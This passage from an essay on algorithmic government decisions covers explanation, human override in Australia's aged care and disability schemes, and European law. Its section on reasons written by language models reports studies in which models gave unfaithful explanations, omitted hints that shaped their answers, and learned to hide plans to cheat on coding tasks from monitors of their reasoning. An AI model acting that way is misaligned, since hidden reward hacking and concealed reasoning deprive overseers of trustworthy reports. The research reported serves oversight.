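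Danaher also considers giving each citizen a personal AI assistant, but objects that few people could build one and that its owner would end up deferring to it. People no longer need to build their own, because a claimant can now photograph a letter and ask a chatbot what it means. The problem of deference remains, since she would be relying on one system she can't check to explain another.

Danaher may exaggerate how opaque public systems are. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, replies that many of them use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, which people can follow branch by branch. This is true of much of the software that governments use now, but less so of language models.

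In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties that governors owe to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have those duties in the way human governors do, so he thinks critics of algocracy need a different argument.

Volkov is asking about a political system that an algorithm oversees, but in a benefits office, the officials who installed the program still owe claimants equal treatment and a lawful decision, whether or not the program itself owes them anything. He and Lazar would disagree about an agency that keeps its system secret but happens to treat everyone correctly. On Volkov's account, it is hard to say what is wrong with this. Lazar says that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. That seems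 too strong, since a fair decision is still fair to the person it concerns even if nobody can see how it was made. But republicans would call the agency's power domination even if it never treated anyone wrongly, because nobody controls a power that nobody can inspect.

### Secrecy, complexity and incomprehensibility

Lazar traces opacity to three sources, which need different remedies. Sometimes the owner of a system knows how it works but won't say, as with SyRI in the Netherlands or the commercial risk score in the case of Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin. A legislature or a court can order disclosure, and an agency can write access into its contracts, although many have not. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on how public bodies buy AI, points out that the supplier may hold the records and reasons a court would need, while the agency remains formally responsible for the decision.

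A system can also be open to inspection but have too many parts for one person to understand. Unemployment insurance had thousands of requirements before anyone automated it, and several teams may have added code over the years. Understanding such a system takes time and money, but it is possible, as the lawyer who worked out the Arkansas home-care algorithm showed.

Even with unlimited time, researchers who can see every number in a large learned model and measure how it behaves may be unable to explain in human terms why the facts of a case led to a particular score. An agency can then use a simpler model, accept an approximate explanation, or not use the model for decisions that need reasons. A system that reasoned beyond human understanding would pose a harder problem, because people might be unable to follow even a true explanation.

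People easily confuse these obstacles, and agencies sometimes benefit from the confusion. When an official says that a system is too complicated to explain, the supplier may not have explained it to him.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a statute offers a housing supplement to tenants who are "likely to keep their homes", and the agency requires a score of at least 0.50 from a model that compares applicants with people who lost their homes. A tenant scores 0.46 and the agency refuses her, but she can't tell which resemblance to those people counted against her. The agency could explain its refusal in several ways.

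| Explanation | What she receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program and the model's learned numbers | Very little without a specialist |
| Factors used | Average applicant 0.58; nine-month tenancy −0.09; two late payments −0.07; steady job +0.04; total 0.46 | Spot a false fact or an improper factor |
| Smallest change | With a twelve-month tenancy she would have scored 0.51 | Correct the date, or wait three months |
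| Legal ground | The section of the statute, the agency's finding and the facts that support it | Dispute the facts or the reading of the law |

Publishing the source code would satisfy a campaigner for openness but would not help the tenant. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, which only makes information available, and effective transparency, which provides information people can understand and use. Outside researchers may still need the code to check the agency's other explanations.

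A list of factors is more useful, but somebody has to produce it. One common method from game theory, Shapley values, adds the tenant's facts to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each fact moves the score. Another method fits a simple model to cases like hers and describes that model instead of the original. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that a simplified model may misrepresent the original, and that building one involves judgement about what to leave out. Officials often don't understand these methods, so they rely on experts, who may work for the company that sold the system. The public then depends on those experts to say what the system does and whether it is fair.

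Pamuk gives the example of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published a great deal about the tool and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool reduces racial disparities, and Pamuk says the county never publicly justified its aims to the families most affected.

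A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, and it is easy to understand without an expert. If the tenant moved in a year ago and the agency has the wrong date, the explanation helps her find the error. If the date is right, she learns only that she must wait three months, while she falls further behind with the rent. Usually many different changes would have been enough, and whoever designed the system chooses which to mention. Pamuk argues that this increases the state's power over people, because they must take the advice on trust. She imagines a parent who receives an algorithm's instruction to move house or accept mental health treatment to get a child back. The parent can hardly refuse, and may not be able to see how the demand would make the child safer.

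Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and contest mistakes. Her example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant who learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. This was evidence that something might be wrong, but most people could not have used it. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed the complaint. Vredenburgh thinks applicants need to know which rule an organisation applied, why it considers the rule appropriate, and what generally brings about the outcome the rule is meant to promote. For the tenant, the last of these would mean learning what helps people keep their homes, which may differ from what raises a score. Vredenburgh would also provide free experts, which reduces the problem of dependence if they work for the claimant and not the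 supplier.

The legal ground is the closest to what people ordinarily call a reason. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that citizens must be able to see that the state treats them as equals, because they disagree about justice and easily misjudge one another's interests. Applied to officials, his idea means that they must have reasons connecting the facts of a case to a law made by the people's representatives, and that the person affected must be able to find out those reasons. The police may fine a driver because a camera recorded her speeding, but not because she owns a sports car and sports car owners often speed.

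A learned model relies on resemblances like the one in the sports-car example. These are relevant to the tenant's case because the statute asks for a prediction, but the legislature never said that two late payments should count against her. A letter that only quotes the statute and states that she is unlikely to keep her home gives her nothing to contest, so the agency also has to give the facts it relied on. Officials need those reasons too. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Frost, 2024) describes public administrations as communities whose members work out what the public's interests require by discussing and criticising one another's work, and an unexplained score gives them little to discuss.

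Even a full account of one refusal doesn't show how a system treats people as a whole. When Britain cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020, an algorithm set grades partly from each school's past results, and almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they had expected. Good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk points out that a minister had authorised the system, that it followed rules and broke no discrimination law, so she thinks it would have passed Lazar's tests. People turned against it once officials explained that they had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep to past averages, because anyone could then see which students those aims had hurt. She wants governments to justify a system's goals, its trade-offs between errors, and its effects on different groups in terms the public can argue about.

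Her criticism of Lazar is a little harsh, since he also wants the value judgements in a system's design put on the public record. Her kind of justification also could not replace the others, because a student who knew exactly why the government feared grade inflation would still not know whether his own grade was right.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write the tenant a clear letter denying the supplement, citing the correct section and mentioning her late payments, but it could write an equally good letter granting it. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, and fluent writing is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

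In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to the prompts they gave two models, for instance by making "(A)" the right answer to every worked example. The models often followed the bias and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. The researchers read 426 explanations of such answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks safer because the reasons come first. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning is complete in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints to the answers in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so detail is not evidence that an account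 is complete.

Those models are old now, but training can produce the same fault in newer ones. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier applied such a penalty deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), they penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its plans and went on cheating. A benefits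 agency could easily make the same mistake. If it marked down every draft that mentioned a claimant's nationality, it might teach the model to stop mentioning nationality while still using it.

People also give reasons that did not influence their decisions. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one furthest to the right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. An official who dislikes a claimant can likewise decide to refuse her and then find a respectable reason.

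Lazar replies that public explanations don't require knowing what officials were thinking. They can set out what procedure an office followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike. Vredenburgh agrees that the motives behind a particular decision are usually unnecessary. Their argument is convincing when the law allows only one result. If a claimant earns too much to qualify, the refusal is correct even if the official disliked her. The argument is less convincing when the law leaves discretion, because the office could then write a defensible letter for either result, and the claimant needs to know what tipped the decision.

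An agency can check the reasons in the letter by changing details in the tenant's file and running it through the model again. No one can test an official this way, because he remembers the first file. If the model still refuses her without the late payments, they may not have decided the case. The agency can then restore them to the file and change her nationality, which the letter never mentions. If the result changes, the letter left something out. The agency has to keep the exact version of the model that made the decision and repeat the test often enough to rule out chance.

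An agency could avoid much of the problem by having the model read the payslips and record the tenant's income, then using a published formula to calculate the award. The stated rule would then be the one that produced the award, and the tenant could check the recorded income against her own papers. This can't be done for a criterion like "hardship", which has no formula.

### What European law requires

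European countries required officials to give reasons before anyone proposed a right to have algorithms explained. Swedish law, for example, requires a clear justification for most decisions that affect someone more than marginally. German administrative law has a similar rule, but an authority may leave out the reasons for a decision issued with automatic equipment if the circumstances of the case don't call for them.

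Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can ask whoever controls the data for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. Dun & Bradstreet would not explain its assessment adequately. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that she was entitled to learn which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).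 It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but sending her the algorithm would not be enough.

datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog, quotes the judgment as requiring an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" matters for letters written by language models, because a plausible account of reasons that played no part would not satisfy it. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

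The right covers decisions that software makes alone and, since the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, credit scores that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 goes further in one respect, because it applies even when an official makes the final decision. It covers listed high-risk systems, including many that assess eligibility for public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on one of these systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for these systems, on which Article 86 depends, until December 2027 at the latest.

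Only the person affected holds these two rights, so the neighbours in Lazar's argument cannot use them. The AI Act's public database is more useful to the neighbours. Suppliers of most listed high-risk systems must register each system's purpose there, with a short description of its data and operating logic. A citizen could learn from an entry that a housing model exists and roughly what data it uses, but not why the agency chose 0.50 as the passing score.

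## Officials who can overrule the system

Suppose the caseworker thinks the model misjudged the tenant. Two late payments helped push the tenant's score below the pass mark, but her letter explains that both fell in a month when her bank had frozen her account by mistake. To change the result, the caseworker would need human override, which is an official's power to replace a system's result with a different one. American officials rely on something like this power when they say that caseworkers still decide.

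### What the caseworker needs in order to disagree

The official first needs the legal power to award the supplement. If the regulations make the score conclusive, his signature on the refusal is a formality, however carefully he reads the file.

He also needs information that the model did not use. If his screen shows only the score and the facts behind it, he can only agree or guess. The letter about the frozen account gives him a reason to disagree, but only if the agency shows it to him.

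Checking a tenant's story with the bank takes time, and an official who must clear 150 files in a working day has about three minutes for each. He must also understand both the statute and the model's score. A recruit who has only worked with the model may have little independent sense of which tenants keep their homes.

Finally, disagreeing with the system must not be harder or riskier for the official than agreeing. An agency can discourage overrides by demanding a page of reasons for each one and nothing for an acceptance, or by treating a high override rate as poor performance. Even without such rules, the official is more exposed to blame when he overrides the system. If he awards the supplement and the applicant loses her flat, the file will show that he ignored a warning, but if he refuses her, nobody will ever know whether she would have managed.

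An office can lack any one of these five things even when a named human signs every decision, and having the other four doesn't make up for it. The agency must also be willing to re-examine its decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report on an Australian visa case, urges the whole public service to do this.

### Australia's aged care tool

Older Australians who want publicly funded nursing, cleaning or help with showering at home must first be assessed. The Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, sorts those who need continuing help into eight funding levels, initially worth about $10,700 to $78,100 a year.

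An assessor interviews the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. It includes 11 established clinical instruments, which the assessor uses as needed. According to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom-of-information law, an algorithm then classifies what the person can do for herself, accounts for how far her needs are already met, and adjusts for "compounding factors" that make her harder to support than others with similar abilities. The result is a funding level or a finding that she is ineligible. A separate algorithm sets her priority in the queue.

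The department tested the questionnaire in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed these data, thought it prudent to run a classification system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding. Its opinion also relied on the possibility that a human would still make the final decision. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the system performed well enough to be used without a human decision-maker.

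*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove assessors' power to override the system. Assessors lost that power when Support at Home began. HelloCare (2026), a news site for the sector, reports that they had expected to use their clinical judgement. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of what the group had intended.

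According to the department's papers from October 2025, an assessor who recommends continuing home support must accept the level that the algorithm produces, because the Aged Care Rules fix the criteria for each level. She may not move someone from level 3 to level 4, and there is no exception for First Nations people. Assessors can still use the override button to recommend short-term programmes, end-of-life care or a residential home, but they must give a reason. The department said it would monitor how often they used the button and raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

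An official called an assessment delegate then approves the level. Neither the delegate nor the assessor, who has visited the older person at home, can change the result, even if both think it is wrong. The assessor may have the training and information she needs, but she lacks the legal power, and her employer has a commercial reason to discourage her from testing the limits of her authority.

Independent senator David Pocock asked the department what the assessors were for. It answered, in effect, that they run the tool. The department could truthfully add that the result depends on answers determined by the assessors' skill, but this awkwardly puts the blame for bad results on them. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent MP Monique Ryan says that the department "missed the point" by attributing bad results to assessors. The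 researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Complaints, and what the reviews found

Officials told a Senate hearing that people made 989 requests for review in the new system's first five months (about 198 a month), compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous system (about 14 a month). The figures appear in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by David Batt, a politician from the opposition Coalition. Aged Care Insite (2026) quotes the aged care minister, Sam Rae, saying that assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, so roughly one assessment in 200 led to a request. That share is a poor measure of how often the results are wrong, since many frail people won't start a formal dispute.

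Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests for review. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so the share of all assessments that reviewers would change must be much lower. The Rules presumably bind reviewers too. If so, many applicants may have succeeded because a reviewer corrected an answer on the questionnaire, and a person whose answers were accurate but whose level was too low would have gained nothing.

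Critics suspected that the algorithm served some people particularly badly. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that errors in the separate instruments compound when an algorithm combines them, and that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex needs. The Taylor Fry review partly supports the worry about cognition, because assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the 2023 trial. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support. The government later created an urgent pathway for people with that disease.

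Advisory panel member Peter Willcocks compared the tool to Robodebt. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* finds the comparison inexact, because Robodebt sent out debts without anyone meeting the people concerned. It draws a closer parallel with disability assessments, where tribunals' powers over budgets are also in dispute. The cases also differ legally, because Robodebt applied a rule that the law did not contain, whereas the aged care rules require assessors to accept the tool's result.

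### From the Senate's vote to January 2027

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the power to override the system. The Senate also voted in favour of restoring it, but Aged Care Insite describes the vote as a motion that does not bind the government.

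In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) recommended giving clinical assessors the power, by 31 December, to override inappropriate results from the tool. She accepted that the tool was meant to ensure consistency but thought it also served to ration care. She added that rationing may save little, since a place in residential care costs taxpayers around $123,000 a year and support at home around $30,000.

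On 26 October the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law gave nobody in the assessment process authority to replace the algorithm's decision, and the public could not find out how the algorithm turned answers into results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which were to explain automated decisions and open them to review, and to have a body audit them.

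The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both were right: the equations were simple enough to inspect, but the published rules left out the part covering compounding factors. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

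The department also defended its testing, pointing to the 22,000 trial assessments and to more than 200,000 later ones that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman did not check whether the algorithm's clinical results were right, so nobody has shown publicly how often it puts people at the wrong level.

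The Ombudsman's main recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the software's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this. A Senate committee then made a similar recommendation, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported on 26 November. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a doctor's summary of the committee's interim report, makes the fair point that letting officials override results would not fix the faults in the software.

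The government plans something narrower, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The new route may help people with rare and complicated conditions, but it is unlikely to do much for a woman with arthritis whose level is one step too low, because her case is ordinary apart from that mistake.

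### The case for consistency

The government has a reasonable argument for the new system. The department wants people with similar needs to receive the same funding, but assessors can disagree. One might put a widow at level 5, while another puts a widow with the same illnesses and the same amount of help from her children at level 4, which pays about $10,000 a year less. The second widow will probably never learn of the difference. Rae says the new system is faster and fairer, and the health and ageing minister, Mark Butler, adds that an earlier Royal Commission had recommended a new assessment system.

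The argument is stronger when money is limited. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* found about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025. If the budget is fixed, a sympathetic assessor who raises one person's level takes money from someone she has never met. Letting her overrule the system also restores some of the power that Sparks and Jayaram wanted software to remove, so her clients again have a reason to please her.

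But treating like cases alike requires knowing which cases are alike. If the algorithm doesn't account for the danger that a man with dementia will leave the gas on, it will consistently treat him like a neighbour who only needs help with the shopping. Officials with some discretion can also refuse to carry out unlawful orders, which a program can't be relied on to do.

The department could have kept most of the consistency by letting assessors raise or lower results if they gave written reasons, and by publishing how often each assessment organisation did so. If assessors had raised 3 per cent of results and most of those concerned dementia, the department would have learned where its algorithm was weak. Because it forbade overrides, it had to wait for complaints to find such weaknesses.

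### What people do with a machine's advice

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and compared what they expect of officials with research on how people perform. Green concluded that people generally can't do what such policies ask of them, which challenges the assumption among defenders of override that officials would use it well. He also concluded that the policies make agencies more comfortable about adopting flawed systems. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system, and to open that evidence to public scrutiny. Waldman and Martin's finding that oversight makes automated decisions more acceptable to the public adds to the worry that these policies encourage the adoption of flawed systems.

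*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments in which participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm's predictions more than the expert's. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. This result did not recur in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had made them wary.

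Field evidence from Allegheny County is encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave the county's child-welfare staff some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had listened to the callers and could look up family records, so they had other information to check the scores against.

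More recent studies suggest that this is hard to achieve when people have less information. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave let people consult a chatbot on reasoning puzzles and secretly made some of its answers wrong. These people were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

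Relying on AI may also erode people's skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational and concerned doctors, so it proves little about benefits offices, but an agency that counts on staff to take over when its model fails should find out whether they can still do the work.

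A low override rate doesn't show whether officials are checking the system's decisions, because it could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading. An agency can find out by planting errors. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners see. A benefits office could slip a few files with known mistakes into each official's queue and record how many the official corrects.

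### Oversight in European law

European law prohibits some fully automated decisions and regulates others. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Public bodies usually rely on legal authorisation, for which Article 22 requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect people.

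An agency might try to escape Article 22 by having an official click "approve". Guidelines that data-protection regulators adopted in 2018 don't count such a token gesture as human involvement. They require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could say that a human had. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed another loophole, because otherwise neither company would have owed her the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR.

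The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score. The court did not say how often staff must follow it, and a score that only selects people for investigation may not affect them seriously enough to qualify. But what officials do with a score matters under the ruling, and an agency's own override records would be good evidence of that.

The AI Act comes closest to listing what the caseworker needs. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the bodies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets how much time each case should get or protects an official whose manager dislikes overrides.

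These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. After the Commission proposed a delay, EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For systems that public authorities already use, the deadline can be as late as 2 August 2030. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

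### A million decisions at fifteen minutes each

Real review takes many staff. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and an official spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 250,000 hours, or about 150 full-time staff at 1,650 working hours a year. An agency that promises review but assigns only five people to those million decisions is making an empty promise, because they have about 30 seconds for each.

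In October 2026 an official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop untenable. The Department of Veterans Affairs does keep one for disability claims, with software gathering and summarising the evidence and an employee making the decision. This saves staff hours of searching for records and leaves some of that time for judgement, but an employee who reads only the summary will miss any evidence the software left out.

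A cheaper method is to check a random sample. Reviewing 2 per cent of a million decisions, or 20,000, takes 5,000 hours, the work of about three staff. If 5 per cent of all decisions were wrong, the reviewers would find around 1,000 errors and could estimate the true rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. They would probably notice a fault like income averaging within days, and the agency could then correct it for everyone.

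But the sample would leave the other 49,000 wrong decisions in place unless the agency traced their causes. It could also miss rare faults. If a fault affected only 50 people, perhaps all with the same unusual illness, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none of them appeared in the sample. Any one claimant would have a one in 50 chance of a human looking at her case.

An agency could add a full review of every refusal. If it refused one application in ten, this would take about 15 more staff, a tenth of the cost of reviewing every application. It would still miss people whose awards are too low, because their applications were approved.

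## Appeals that can change the outcome

Rechecking refusals won't catch an award that is too low, so the woman who receives it has to challenge it herself. Contestability means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it before someone who can change it. Human override depends on an official spotting a mistake about a stranger, whereas an appeal starts with the person who knows the facts, such as when she moved into her flat. Pettit thinks a state avoids dominating people partly by letting them contest what it does.

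### What a working appeal needs

Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1970, American agencies have had to offer people notice and a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that computers weaken both this protection and the public's usual chance to comment on an agency's general rules before they take effect. Programmers who translate policy into code can change it by mistake, so the program applies a rule that nobody could comment on. In Colorado, Citron's main example, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which went on to make hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. An appeal against such a system should therefore correct the person's own result and expose the bad rule.

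Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says that people need a "credible second look", meaning a way for ordinary people to challenge a decision, an impartial body to reconsider it, and remedies that repair the harm and help the institution learn. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, so he is claiming that people will accept power more readily if they have these things. He warns that organisations can also win acceptance with procedures that change very little. The right to rule, unlike acceptance, depends on whether the second look works.

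Suppose a model refuses a tenant a housing supplement because the agency's records list her tenancy as nine months instead of twelve. To appeal, she first has to learn about the decision. Michigan's unemployment agency posted many MiDAS fraud notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some missed the 30-day appeal deadline and found out only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

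The notice also has to give reasons. If the tenant's letter says only that she is unlikely to keep her home, she may send proof of her income, which nobody disputes, and lose. She would know to send her lease if the letter mentioned the nine months. Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that officials could give the real reasons and a reviewer could trace any error.

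Many people can't appeal alone. ACD's *Appealing an NDIS decision*, a guide for Australian parents of disabled children, warns that advocacy organisations may have waiting lists. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, the agency that runs Australia's disability scheme generally has 90 days to reconsider its own decision, and the person then has 28 days to take the matter to a tribunal. Even if 28 days would otherwise be reasonable, an advocate with a six-week waiting list can't help her meet that deadline. A successful appeal can also come too late for someone who gets no money while she waits, such as a tenant who wins only after her landlord has evicted her.

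The reviewer must be free to disagree with the first decision. Australia's NDIA promises in *Reviewing our decisions* (2025) that the staff member who reconsiders a case will not have worked on the original decision. That is a reasonable way to catch slips, but a colleague who follows the same internal policy is unlikely to reject it. Citron also worried that hearing officers would trust the computer too much. She wanted agencies to train them about this bias and make them explain in detail any reliance on the computer's results. Abiri adds that reviewers need a guaranteed right to see the record, including material about the model where the decision depended on it.

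A reviewer who can only send a case back to the agency may achieve nothing. If the agency runs the tenant's file through the same program with the same date, the tenant will get the same refusal, however many appeals she wins. The reviewer needs the power to replace the agency's decision. Australians call this merits review. A tribunal decides the case again, whereas a court conducting judicial review asks only whether the decision was lawful.

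Finally, the agency has to learn from the appeals it loses. In Robodebt, Terry Carney's tribunal rulings against income averaging went unpublished and the department carried on averaging. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules changed in response. American courts weigh an extra safeguard's value to the claimant against its expense to the government, and Citron argued that they should also count the benefit to other people affected by the same fault. Paying an expert $20,000 to examine the software is hard to justify by one tenant's claim of $300 a month, but the same fault may have affected thousands of others. Without a way to learn from appeals, change is slow. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which collects disputes over AI systems, records a timespan of seven years for the Arkansas home-care case and eight for the Dutch childcare scandal.

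### Australia's disability insurance scheme

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for personal care, equipment, therapy and other help for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library briefing *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government wants to slow the scheme's growth and expects its latest reforms to keep spending $37.8 billion below earlier projections over four years.

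Until now, planners have considered which individual supports a person reasonably needs, and the Administrative Review Tribunal could reconsider those supports one by one. Under a new approach, an assessor will interview the person using a structured questionnaire, I-CAN version 6. A method set out in the minister's rules will then convert the findings into a total budget, which an official called a delegate approves.

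In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing to staff of the National Disability Insurance Agency. According to the report, a computer program would generate people's plans, staff would have no discretion to amend them, and the Tribunal would lose the authority to alter a plan or reinstate funding. *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) then reported that the agency's executives had confirmed that participants would lose most external appeals over total funding.

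The agency replied that I-CAN was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) argue in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that a human's involvement makes a system less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. They are right that the agency's reply misses the point, because people can ask the questions or sign the plan without being able to change the sum, as the aged care assessors discovered.

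Official documents describe the Tribunal's powers more precisely than the early reports did. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) explains that the Tribunal will still have the same powers as the delegate and follow the same rules. The Tribunal may consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs accurately and whether the delegate applied the budget method correctly. It may also arrange a full or partial new assessment, which could raise the person's assessed needs, lower them or leave them unchanged. But nobody can appeal against the assessment on its own, only against the decision to approve a plan based on it.

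The Law Society of NSW (2026) complained during consultation that it was unclear what powers the Tribunal would keep. The department's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the official guide to the bill, confirms that the Tribunal may arrange a replacement assessment. The department's summaries of the later amendments, made in July and August, list no change to the Tribunal's powers. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIA.

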